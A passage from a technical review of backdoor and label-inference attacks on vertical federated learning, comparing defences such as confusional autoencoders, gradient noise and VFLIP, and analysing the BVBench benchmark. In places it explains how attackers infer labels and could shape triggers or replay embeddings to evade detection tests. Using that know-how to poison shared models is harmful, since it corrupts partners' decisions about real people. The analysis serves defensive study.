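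The suggested defence against those attackers combines CoAE with discretised gradients, where each gradient value is rounded to one of a few levels (12 in this test). Rounding alone was effective against model completion, but it reduced the shared model's accuracy by about 14 percentage points. It also preserved the gradients' signs, so direct inference still worked. The combination reduced the accuracy of passive model completion to 31.7% and that of the shared model by less than two points. It was much less effective against active model completion, which still labelled 64.0% of samples correctly. Raising λ₂ to 1 reduced this to 55.0%, but the shared model's accuracy fell to 67.4%.

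### Results against the replacement attack

The replacement attack used a gradient multiplier of γ = 10. The tests covered MNIST, five classes of NUS-WIDE and 20 classes of CIFAR-100. Liu, Zou and colleagues report, in graphs, that CoAE lowered the attack success rate about as much as gradient noise did, while keeping the model more accurate. Sparsification did badly on both measures.

They also tested three attackers working together. They divided the CIFAR-100 images among four parties, and each of the three passive parties added one pixel of a three-pixel trigger. Without a defence, this attack was much stronger than the single-party version, even though its trigger was smaller. CoAE still kept the attack success rate low and model accuracy high, and did better than noise or sparsification.

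These results are surprising at first because the attacker knows some target-class samples, all of which share one disguised label, so it should be able to train its bottom model towards that label. Liu, Zou and their co-authors credit the confusion for the defence's success, since more confusion led to a lower attack success rate. Confusion probably helps because a copied gradient is less useful when the label is soft.

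With true labels, the gradient for a low-risk customer is always negative on "low" and positive on the other classes. Copying it repeatedly therefore keeps raising the triggered record's "low" score. With a disguised label of (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), the signs depend on the customer's latest output:

| Output for the known low-risk customer | Gradient the attacker copies |
|---|---|
| (0.08, 0.55, 0.37) | (−0.02, 0.05, −0.03) |
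| (0.13, 0.46, 0.41) | (0.03, −0.04, 0.01) |

These two gradients nearly cancel out. Early in training the copied gradient is more consistent, but it measures the known customer's error, not the triggered record's. It doesn't shrink when the triggered record's output reaches the disguised label, so multiplying it by ten could easily push the output past that label. With true labels, overshooting does no harm because raising the "low" score further doesn't change the prediction from "low".

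The version of the attack that adds 1 to one gradient entry and subtracts 1 from another has a similar problem, because the attacker would first have to work out the right numbers to add. In the example, turning a high-risk customer's gradient into a low-risk one requires adding (0.4, −0.1, −0.3).

### When the attacker puts its trigger on known samples

VILLAIN, which adds a trigger to the embeddings of target-class samples, avoids this difficulty. The insurer itself trains the top model to output (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) for a low-risk customer's triggered embedding, and its gradients do measure that record's error. If the model learns to associate the trigger with that output, a high-risk applicant with the trigger will get about the same output. The insurer's decoder will then translate it to "low", so the wearable maker never needs to know the disguised label.

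The disguise may not stop VILLAIN from finding more low-risk customers by swapping embeddings. If the known customer and the one VILLAIN tests are both low risk, they have the same disguised label, so a well-trained model still produces a gradient near zero. If the second customer is high risk, the gradient on the class scores is (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3). Its length is 0.51, which is less than the roughly 1.41 it would be with true labels but still larger than the near-zero gradient for a low-risk customer.

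Hu and colleagues tested CoAE against attackers that already knew some labels. They used two parties and a top network with four layers.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CINIC-10: attack success | CINIC-10: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 91.0% → 81.1% | 72.3% → 63.9% | 93.6% → 1.3% | 58.1% → 41.2% |
| BASL | 94.0% → 6.2% | 72.6% → 41.6% | 93.7% → 31.5% | 57.8% → 38.0% |
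| Naseri's BadVFL | 73.1% → 59.0% | 71.9% → 70.5% | 93.6% → 0.4% | 58.1% → 34.0% |
| Mask | 88.7% → 83.3% | 72.4% → 61.3% | 92.9% → 0.3% | 57.2% → 41.7% |

On CIFAR-10, three of the four attacks still worked most of the time. CoAE greatly reduced only BASL's success rate, and the shared model lost 31 percentage points of accuracy in that test. On CINIC-10, the low success rates also came with large losses of accuracy.

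Some of the CINIC-10 rates are too low for a model that makes so many mistakes. At 41.2% accuracy, ordinary errors should put about 6.5% of images from other classes in the target class if the errors are spread evenly across classes. The rates of 0.3% to 1.3% suggest that the defended model hardly ever predicted the target class, with or without a trigger.

These accuracy losses are far larger than those in the original paper. The original tests had no top network, which may explain some of the difference. Hu and colleagues also give results for only one version of CoAE, so a different λ₂ might have preserved more accuracy.

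They cite the paper that introduced BASL for the finding that CoAE can fail when the attacker knows some labels. Their own results for BASL on CIFAR-10 don't support this very well, but those on Bank Marketing do. There, BASL still succeeded 98.9% of the time, down from 100%, and clean accuracy barely changed, at 89.5%. The Mask attack still succeeded every time. VILLAIN's success rate fell to zero, but accuracy was 88.1%, so again the model may simply have always predicted a refusal.

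Liu, Lou and colleagues found that CoAE also had little effect on the triggerless attack, especially on complex datasets. This fits the model-completion results, since both attacks rely on a bottom model that has learned to separate the classes.

### Noise and differential privacy

The insurer can also try to hide the labels by making its gradients less informative. The simplest method is to add random noise. Differential privacy puts a formal limit on how much a result reveals about any one record, usually by clipping (shortening) long gradients before adding noise.

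In the earlier example, a low-risk customer's gradient was (−0.341, 0.242, 0.099). Clipping it to a length of 0.2 gives (−0.159, 0.113, 0.046). If the insurer then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the first entry has about a 94% chance of being negative, and the third has about a 32% chance. This would confuse an attacker that saw only one gradient. But the wearable maker receives a gradient for the same customer in every epoch, and averaging ten of them would reduce the noise by about two thirds.

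Noise also affects the wearable maker's honest training, so it can greatly reduce accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 comparison above, it cut gradient inversion to 14.4%, better than CoAE, but the shared model's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 46.9%. In the test against direct inference, the same noise setting did not affect model accuracy, so the two tests probably differed in other ways too.

Zhao and colleagues point out that gradients vary in size between datasets, so a level of noise that has no effect in one system can ruin another. They averaged the effects of gradient noise and of gradient pruning, a form of sparsification, over nine attacks. Each cell gives the result with no defence, with noise and with pruning.

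| Dataset | Attack success: none / noise / pruning | Clean accuracy: none / noise / pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 37.3% / 33.6% / 34.6% | 63.7% / 41.0% / 60.3% |
| KU-HAR (movement data) | 20.5% / 15.7% / 20.1% | 62.8% / 40.9% / 58.9% |
| PTB-XL | 49.5% / 24.4% / 39.3% | 41.9% / 14.2% / 35.6% |
| Vehicle | 73.7% / 57.2% / 67.3% | 83.7% / 82.7% / 84.7% |
| NUS-WIDE | 82.8% / 54.4% / 79.1% | 78.1% / 75.9% / 78.7% |

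On the first three datasets, noise reduced accuracy too much for the protection it gave. On NUS-WIDE, it nearly removed the effect of the triggers and reduced accuracy by about two points. A trigger that did nothing would still have a success rate of about 50% there, because this version of NUS-WIDE has two classes and the test includes triggered samples that already belong to the target class. Noise also raised utility recovery from 49.4% to 71.6% on NUS-WIDE and from 35.7% to 53.7% on Vehicle. Zhao and colleagues didn't test CoAE.

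The colluding attackers that Lee and colleagues describe infer labels without gradients, so gradient noise affects them less. They should be able to avoid CoAE just as easily. They also don't need perfect labels, as long as true target-class samples greatly outnumber the wrong ones.

Hu and colleagues tried a more drastic measure, having the active party send fake gradients. On CIFAR-10 this cut VILLAIN's success rate to 5.5% but raised BASL's from 94.0% to 100%. Clean accuracy fell from about 72% to between 30% and 38%, presumably because the honest party received fake gradients too.

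Noise in the embeddings works differently because it can blur the trigger itself. In Naseri and colleagues' trial, the active party added noise to the embeddings it received, not to the gradients it returned, so the defence's success there doesn't show that noise can hide the labels.

### Why sparsification keeps the wrong part of the gradient

Gradient sparsification sets the smallest entries of a gradient to zero and returns only the largest. It began as a way to reduce communication, and it is poorly suited to hiding labels. With true labels, the gradient on the class scores is S_y − 1 for the true class y and S_j for every other class. The probabilities sum to 1, so

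|S_y − 1| = sum of S_j over all the wrong classes

The entry for the true class is therefore as large as all the others combined, and is the last one that sparsification would remove.

This helps to explain the gradient inversion result in the CIFAR-10 comparison, where sparsification reduced the shared model's accuracy to 18.2% but still left the attacker with 87.4% label accuracy. Sparsification did stop direct inference, but it also reduced the shared model's accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing.

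### What VFLAIR found

Zou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *VFLAIR*, compared eight defences, including CoAE, against label inference, the replacement attack and other threats. Two of the researchers, Zou and Yang Liu, had also helped to develop CoAE. VFLAIR combines attack success a and lost accuracy d, both as fractions, into one score:

score = 1 / (1 + √(0.5a² + 0.5d²))

A perfect defence scores 1. The score doesn't separate the two problems, but it does set an upper limit on attack success:

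a ≤ √2 × (1/score − 1)

The table applies this limit to the replacement attack on NUS-WIDE, with five classes and no top network.

| Defence | Score | Highest possible attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual-information penalty | 0.733 | 51% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.728 | 53% |
| Gradient perturbation | 0.719 | 55% |
| CoAE, λ₂ = 1 | 0.683 | 66% |
| CoAE, λ₂ = 0, with discretised gradients | 0.682 | 66% |
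| Sparsification | 0.642 | 79% |

The mutual-information penalty limits how much the embeddings reveal about the labels. Gradient perturbation mixes in gradients from other classes.

Unless CoAE reduced the model's accuracy severely, the attack must have succeeded close to 66% of the time. Even if accuracy had fallen by ten percentage points, the success rate would still have been about 65%. This is much less encouraging than the 2021 results. However, the attack may not have caused all of these successes, because the trigger in NUS-WIDE is a tag that occurs naturally in some samples, and some of those samples may really belong to the target class.

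Adding discretised gradients to CoAE improved its defence against label inference but not against the replacement backdoor attack. With five classes, the combination scored 0.866 against label inference, higher than the mutual-information penalty's best score of 0.856.

On CIFAR-10, the replacement attack was too weak for a useful comparison. Even the weakest setting of another defence, a penalty on the correlation between embeddings and labels, scored 0.916, so at most 13% of triggered images were classified as the target class. CoAE scored 0.921 with λ₂ = 0 but only 0.848 with λ₂ = 1. Either the attack became more successful as confusion increased, which would contradict the original paper's finding that confusion weakens the backdoor, or the model lost at least 22 percentage points of accuracy, which would contradict its finding that CoAE reduces accuracy only slightly.

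### Decisions with only two classes

CoAE has the least room to disguise a label when there are only two classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". The entropy term pushes both labels towards (0.5, 0.5), but the decoder couldn't tell them apart if they both reached it. If the encoder also has to move each label away from its true class, it might produce (0.4, 0.6) for "approve" and (0.6, 0.4) for "refuse", which is a softer version of swapping them.

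At the start of training, when the model gives each class a probability of about 0.5, the two kinds of customer produce opposite gradients:

| True class | Gradient on "approve" | Gradient on "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Refuse | −0.1 | 0.1 |

An attacker that knows one approved customer can identify the others by the direction of their gradients. Liu, Zou and colleagues report low label-inference accuracy for CoAE in two-class tests, but with two classes, an attacker whose guesses are nearly always wrong can recover most of the labels by reversing them.

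Zou and colleagues tested an attack that compares gradient directions in this way. On two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacker had the gradient of one known sample, and CoAE scored between 0.586 and 0.592. A defence with no effect on the attack or the model's accuracy would score 0.586 against an attack that always worked. A lender using CoAE to hide which loans it approved would therefore have almost no protection once the attacker knew of one approved customer.

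## What an independent benchmark found about the attacks and defences

The original papers used different networks, numbers of parties and amounts of poison, so their results are hard to compare. For example, VILLAIN's reported success rate on CIFAR-10 without a defence ranges from 7.85% to 100%, depending on who ran it and how. In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues released BVBench, which runs nine attacks and eight defences under one set-up. They didn't propose an attack or defence of their own, so they had no method to favour.

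### One set-up for every method

BVBench trains every system for 50 epochs with the Adam optimiser and the same learning rate. Systems with the same kind of data generally use the same kinds of network. More than half of the original papers provided no official code, so the team rebuilt some methods from scratch. When a rebuilt method didn't reproduce its published results, they contacted the original researchers.

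The main experiments use five datasets whose features fall naturally into separate groups. KU-HAR and PTB-XL come from *MARS-VFL*, a benchmark that gathers data from practical applications because few real vertical datasets are public. The other three come from VertiBench, an earlier benchmark. CIFAR-10 serves mainly to check the rebuilt methods.

| Dataset | Data | Parties | Classes | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
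| Satellite | Images | 16 | 4 | 3,927 |
| KU-HAR | Movement data | 2 | 18 | 20,750 |
| PTB-XL | Heart recordings and tables | 3 | 5 | 16,244 |
| Vehicle | Tables | 2 | 3 | 78,823 |
| NUS-WIDE | Tables | 5 | 2 | 269,648 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images, split artificially | 2 | 10 | 60,000 |

"Clean accuracy" has an unusual meaning in BVBench. For each class, Zhao and colleagues calculate the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

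Precision is the share of the model's predictions of a class that are correct, and recall is the share of that class's samples that the model labels correctly. Clean accuracy is the average F1 over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Utility recovery is the same average for triggered samples.

### The score of a trigger that does nothing

The attack success rate also gives each class equal weight. For a target class t, it is

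ASR_t = (1/C) Σ_c q(c→t)

where C is the number of classes and q(c→t) is the share of triggered samples from class c that the model assigns to t. The sum includes the target class itself. A triggered low-risk customer whom the model correctly calls "low risk" therefore counts as a success for an attacker targeting "low risk".

This means that even a useless trigger gets a positive score. Suppose the insurer's model makes these predictions, and the wearable maker's trigger doesn't change any of them:

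| True class | Predicted "low" | Predicted "medium" | Predicted "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| High | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Average, or ASR for this target | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The average over the three targets is 33.3%, and it would be the same for any other predictions. Every row must add up to 100%, because each sample gets exactly one prediction, so

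(1/C) Σ_t ASR_t = (1/C²) Σ_c Σ_t q(c→t) = C/C² = 1/C

A trigger with no effect therefore scores 10% on CIFAR-10, 33.3% on Vehicle and 50% on NUS-WIDE. A model that predicts the same class for every input also scores 1/C, because it always hits one target and never hits the others.

A score can still fall below 1/C. The derivation assumes one model for all targets, but the attacker poisons a new model for each target, and the poisoning may make that model predict the target class less often.

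### Which attacks worked

The next table gives the attack success rates in per cent, averaged over all target classes. BASL appears in the benchmark as BackSplitVFL. HijackVFL is the attack by Qiu and colleagues, BAEVFL targets systems that encrypt their exchanges, and LMP and PMP poison the embeddings that the attacker sends.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KU-HAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
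|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trigger with no effect* | *10.0* | *25.0* | *5.6* | *20.0* | *33.3* | *50.0* |
| BASL | 88.0 | 100.0 | 72.1 | 98.8 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
| LMP | 92.0 | 69.4 | 36.4 | 58.3 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| PMP | 49.6 | 29.8 | 42.5 | 32.9 | 90.6 | 94.3 |
| HijackVFL | 64.1 | 38.9 | 7.8 | 28.8 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
| LFBA | 26.3 | 21.1 | 7.9 | 78.4 | 95.1 | 98.4 |
| Xuan's BadVFL | 57.2 | 26.2 | 6.8 | 73.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 |
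| BAEVFL | 68.1 | 27.5 | 5.6 | 27.9 | 33.3 | 70.0 |
| VILLAIN | 10.0 | 15.1 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 40.9 | 55.3 |
| Naseri's BadVFL | 15.5 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 20.4 | 36.6 | 49.9 |

On both Satellite and KU-HAR, six of the nine attacks scored at most five points above what a trigger with no effect would score. VILLAIN scored 9.99% on CIFAR-10, which means it had no effect there, and Naseri's BadVFL had almost no effect on any of the five natural datasets.

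Zhao and colleagues conclude that no attack performs strongly on every dataset. BASL nearly does, with success rates between 72% and 100%. But it needs several labelled samples of the target class, and on Satellite it lowered clean accuracy from 66.8% to 57.2%.

Some of the weaker attacks reduced clean accuracy by more than that. VILLAIN cut it from 62.9% to 12.4% on KU-HAR, a drop an insurer would notice immediately. On Vehicle and NUS-WIDE, no attack reduced clean accuracy by even one percentage point.

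On Satellite, triggers in the embedding were generally more effective than triggers in the raw data, whether the attacker supplied half of the top model's input or a sixteenth. The researchers suggest that a trigger in the raw data weakens as it passes through the bottom model. This isn't a general rule, because LFBA and Xuan's BadVFL put their triggers in the raw data and were among the strongest attacks on Vehicle and NUS-WIDE.

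### Why VILLAIN scored so much lower than before

Three attacks did much worse on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark than in their original papers. VILLAIN fell from 98.68% to 9.99%, Naseri's BadVFL from 85% to 15.49%, and Xuan's BadVFL from 94.98% to 57.19%. BASL fell much less, from 94.0% in the tests by Hu and colleagues to 88.04%.

Other researchers have made VILLAIN work on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues reached 99.82% with two parties and ResNet-18 bottom models, as in BVBench. But they tuned the attack for the best result and poisoned 5% of the data, rather than VILLAIN's default of 1%. Hu and colleagues reached 91.0% by assuming that the attacker already knew enough labels.

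Poor label inference is a likely reason for VILLAIN's failure in BVBench, as it probably was when Liu, Lou and colleagues got only 7.85%. VILLAIN finds its samples by comparing the lengths of gradients with fixed thresholds, and a different optimiser could change how quickly those gradients shrink. How the active party combines embeddings probably matters less. Bai and colleagues tried five ways of combining them on CIFAR-10, and VILLAIN succeeded at least 83% of the time with each.

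BVBench therefore shows that VILLAIN can fail badly when nobody adapts it to the system, but not that it can't work. A real attacker can't see its success rate during training, so it might well run into the same problem. An attacker that knew the task could try the attack on similar data first and might do better. *HASSLE* had already attributed the limited effectiveness of earlier attacks to imprecise label inference and poor conditions for planting the backdoor.

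When a paper gave no settings for a dataset, Zhao and colleagues used that paper's CIFAR-10 settings. This may have weakened some attacks on the natural datasets, but it can't explain low scores on CIFAR-10.

### Common classes, several targets and several attackers

Nearly all the attacks on Satellite worked best when they targeted the most common class. Part of this advantage would exist without a trigger, because a model that is unsure often guesses the most common class. In the insurer example, a useless trigger scores 50% for "low" and 25% for each of the other classes. A fair test would compare the attack's score for each target class with the score a useless trigger gets for that class.

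The bias became stronger when one attacker targeted all the classes at once. BASL succeeded 100% of the time for the most common class and never for the others. The attacker had fewer labelled samples for each class, because Zhao and colleagues gave it no extra ones for this test. They also found that triggers for different classes can interfere with one another.

On NUS-WIDE, two attackers with the same target did substantially better than one, while two with different targets did worse. NUS-WIDE has only two classes, so attackers with different targets want opposite predictions.

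Even a single attack can be unstable. On Vehicle, BAEVFL's success rate fell from 100% to 0% within two consecutive epochs and was back at 100% two epochs later. The result also depended heavily on the random seed. BAEVFL's average of 33.33% on Vehicle could therefore mean that its trigger worked perfectly for one of the three targets and failed for the other two, or that the trigger had no effect.

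This instability is a problem for the attacker as well as for the benchmark. The insurer decides when training stops, so the wearable maker can't end it at an epoch when its backdoor happens to work.

### How the defences compared

For the defences, Zhao and colleagues report averages over all nine attacks and all target classes. On Satellite and KU-HAR, most of the attacks had little or no effect to begin with, so those averages say little about defence. Vehicle and NUS-WIDE are more informative:

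| Defence | Vehicle: attack success | Vehicle: clean accuracy | Vehicle: utility recovery | NUS-WIDE: attack success | NUS-WIDE: clean accuracy | NUS-WIDE: utility recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trigger with no effect* | *33.3* | | | *50.0* | | |
| None | 73.7 | 83.7 | 35.7 | 82.8 | 78.1 | 49.4 |
| VFLIP | 33.6 | 22.4 | 21.3 | 50.0 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| VFLMonitor | 29.0 | 62.5 | 31.8 | 60.1 | 76.7 | 73.2 |
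| UBD | 72.1 | 83.1 | 31.6 | 72.5 | 76.9 | 59.0 |
| GBD | 37.6 | 81.1 | 32.1 | 71.8 | 74.0 | 47.9 |
| Gradient pruning | 67.3 | 84.7 | 39.7 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 53.2 |
| Gradient noise | 57.2 | 82.7 | 53.7 | 54.4 | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Embedding normalisation | 73.8 | 84.7 | 42.5 | 54.0 | 76.7 | 68.3 |
| Embedding dropout | 75.4 | 84.6 | 42.0 | 78.4 | 78.7 | 54.8 |

With GBD on Vehicle, the attacks' success rate was 37.61%, only about four points above the no-effect score, which is what a useless trigger would get. Without a defence, the attacks scored 40.4 points above that level, so GBD removed about 89% of their effect. On NUS-WIDE, it removed only about a third.

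GBD still didn't restore the right answers. Its utility recovery on Vehicle was 32.06%, lower than with no defence. Yuan and colleagues designed GBD to detect triggered samples, not to repair them, so this is less of a failure than it would be for VFLIP or UBD. An insurer could send the flagged applications to a person.

On Vehicle, attacks succeeded more often with gradient noise than with GBD, but utility recovery was much higher, at 53.69%. An insurer that cared mainly about correct risk grades would prefer gradient noise, even though it does worse on the usual measure, attack success rate.

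On NUS-WIDE, VFLMonitor's utility recovery was 73.24%, only 3.5 points below its clean accuracy, so Zhao and colleagues' claim that none of the defences restores correct predictions is too strong for that dataset. Two general methods, gradient noise and embedding normalisation, also lowered attack success on NUS-WIDE further than VFLMonitor, UBD or GBD did, with similar clean accuracy. This counts against the clear advantage that Zhao and colleagues see for defences designed for vertical systems, although embedding normalisation had no effect on attack success on Vehicle.

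None of the defences offered much protection against colluding attackers with the same target. Attacks on several classes at once remained about as successful as attacks on one.

### UBD's results outside its original tests

Universal Backdoor Defense (UBD), which estimates a trigger and retrains the top model to ignore it, reduced the average attack success rate on Vehicle only from 73.68% to 72.05%. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, UBD had cut VILLAIN's success rate to 2.22% on NUS-WIDE and 1.35% on CIFAR-10.

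These results don't directly contradict each other. The original paper tested UBD against two attacks, VILLAIN and the replacement attack. BVBench doesn't include the replacement attack, and its version of VILLAIN has little effect on most datasets, so it hardly tests UBD against either.

UBD handles the other attacks poorly. Six attacks succeeded at least 87% of the time on Vehicle, averaging about 92%. If UBD left the three weaker attacks unchanged, these six must still have averaged about 90% under it. UBD's calculation requires a trigger to shift every embedding by the same amount, and some of the six use triggers that don't.

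BVBench's set-up may also have put UBD at a disadvantage. Part of UBD's retraining uses statistics from batch normalisation layers in the top model, and Chen and colleagues found that this part helps considerably. BVBench uses two-layer top models, and its list of settings doesn't mention batch normalisation.

### Why VFLIP's result looks like a breakdown

VFLIP's results on NUS-WIDE are what a model would produce if it always gave the same answer. The attack success rate is exactly 50.00%, which looks like complete removal of the attacks, but clean accuracy and utility recovery are both 41.94%. If the larger class contained about 72% of the records, always predicting it would give an F1 of 0.839 for that class and 0 for the other, an average of 41.9%. The trigger couldn't change the model's answer, so the score would be the same for triggered samples.

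VFLIP's other results fit this explanation. If a model gives every triggered sample the same answer, each attack on each target scores either 0% or 100%. Satellite has nine attacks and four targets, or 36 combinations, and VFLIP averages 30.56%, or 11/36. On PTB-XL, which has 45 combinations, it averages 24.44%, or 11/45. Gradient noise also averages 24.44% on PTB-XL, where it cut clean accuracy to 14.24%, so it may have caused a similar breakdown.

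Zhao and colleagues report that on Satellite, VFLIP kept attack success below 10% for three target classes but made attacks targeting the most common class more successful. A model that predicted the most common class for nearly every input would show the same pattern regardless of the trigger, so this result probably isn't evidence that VFLIP helps attackers who target that class.

VFLIP's breakdown in BVBench is hard to reconcile with its original tests. Cho and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 80% with VFLIP on a five-class version of NUS-WIDE, and over 90% on Bank Marketing, so tabular data alone doesn't explain the breakdown. BVBench's autoencoder, with settings chosen for CIFAR-10, may have learned to rebuild every record as roughly the average record, which would leave the top model unable to tell records apart.

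BVBench probably underestimates what a careful defender could get from VFLIP. Zhao and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't need tuning for each dataset, since the active party can't measure attack success. That is a good reason not to tune a detection threshold to minimise attack success, but an insurer can still measure clean accuracy on its own labelled customers. If that accuracy fell from 84% to 22%, the insurer would retrain the autoencoder or stop using it.

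The main defence results also leave out CIFAR-10, which BVBench includes to check reimplemented methods. Results on CIFAR-10 would have helped show whether VFLIP fails because of the natural data or the new implementation.

### A simple test that separates effective attacks

The most encouraging result for defenders comes from BVBench's measure of stealth. It looks only at the largest number in a party's embedding, ignoring the sign:

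r = max_i |E_i|

The defender then finds F(r), the share of that party's training embeddings whose largest number is no bigger than r, and calculates

S = min(1, 2(1 − F(r)))

An embedding at or below the median scores 1. One that exceeds 99% of the training embeddings scores 0.02.

The ROC-AUC results given earlier are based on this score. They were close to 1.0 for effective attacks and about 0.6 to 0.7 for weak ones. One version of the test compares each embedding with others of the same true class, and the other compares it with embeddings from all classes. Their results had a correlation of 0.98, so the insurer could probably use the second version on new applicants whose class it doesn't know.

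To avoid detection, BASL keeps its trigger within the maximum size found among clean embeddings, but the trigger can still stand out because that maximum is itself extremely unusual. For example, if 99% of customers have no value above 3 and one customer has an 8, a trigger of 8 satisfies BASL's rule but fails the test.

The test also works when a small share of the training embeddings is poisoned. If 5% of them contain the trigger and rank above all the clean ones, a new triggered embedding still scores no more than about 0.10. With 30% poisoned, which is possible when there are only two classes, it could score 0.60 and look fairly normal.

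This simple test works where more elaborate detectors fail. VFLMonitor reduces each party's embedding to a short list of likely classes, which discards the embedding's size. According to Zhao and colleagues, VFLIP detects attacks well on Vehicle but then fails to rebuild usable embeddings. That case doesn't fit their suggestion that unreliable detection explains poor utility recovery.

The two kinds of result also measure different things. ROC-AUC compares triggered and clean samples across every possible threshold, whereas a working defence has to use one. Suppose the insurer's threshold catches every attack but also flags 1% of honest applicants. If one applicant in a thousand carries a trigger, the insurer will get about ten false alarms for every attack caught. Zhao and colleagues didn't turn their test into a ninth defence, so its effect on clean accuracy and utility recovery is unknown.

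### Attacks designed to pass the test

Most of the nine attacks were not designed to keep the largest value in their embeddings small. Only BASL and VILLAIN limit their embeddings for stealth, and VILLAIN mostly failed in BVBench.

An attacker that knew about the test could spread its trigger across more of the embedding's numbers. In an embedding of 512 numbers, a trigger of length 1 can change one number by 1 or every number by about 0.044. A linear top model could learn to respond equally strongly to either. The test would have missed the trigger in the earlier two-number example, which produced (0.7, −0.3). That combination was unusual, but its largest number was ordinary for an honest customer.

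Qiu and colleagues describe another way to avoid extreme values, called a replay attack. The attacker saves its genuine embeddings for samples that the model confidently assigns to the target class, then sends one of them in place of another person's embedding. The embedding's size would reveal the attack only if the saved embeddings were unusually large. Comparing it with the other parties' embeddings would be more likely to reveal the attack.

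Some recent attacks are designed to evade detection. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Poisoning*, add a penalty for embeddings that depart from normal statistics, and report that their attacks have high success rates and remain hard to detect. They use their own measure of stealth, so it isn't clear how their attacks would do on BVBench's test. *VTarbel* (2025) describes an attack at prediction time that evaded two anomaly detectors. The close link between success and detectability in BVBench may therefore hold only for attacks that weren't designed to evade detection.

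### Methods that BVBench leaves out

BVBench doesn't test FILTER or the confusional autoencoder, so its poor results for other defences don't show how well these two work. It also omits the triggerless attack of Liu, Lou and colleagues. The size test might catch that attack's amplified embeddings on simple data, but the similar length limit described earlier worked much less well on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

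Newer defences continue to appear, such as *ProtoGuard-SL*, which checks whether embeddings are consistent with others of the same class. BVBench doesn't include it either. As of early December 2026, the tested methods' developers appear not to have published a reply, and no one appears to have independently rerun the benchmark.
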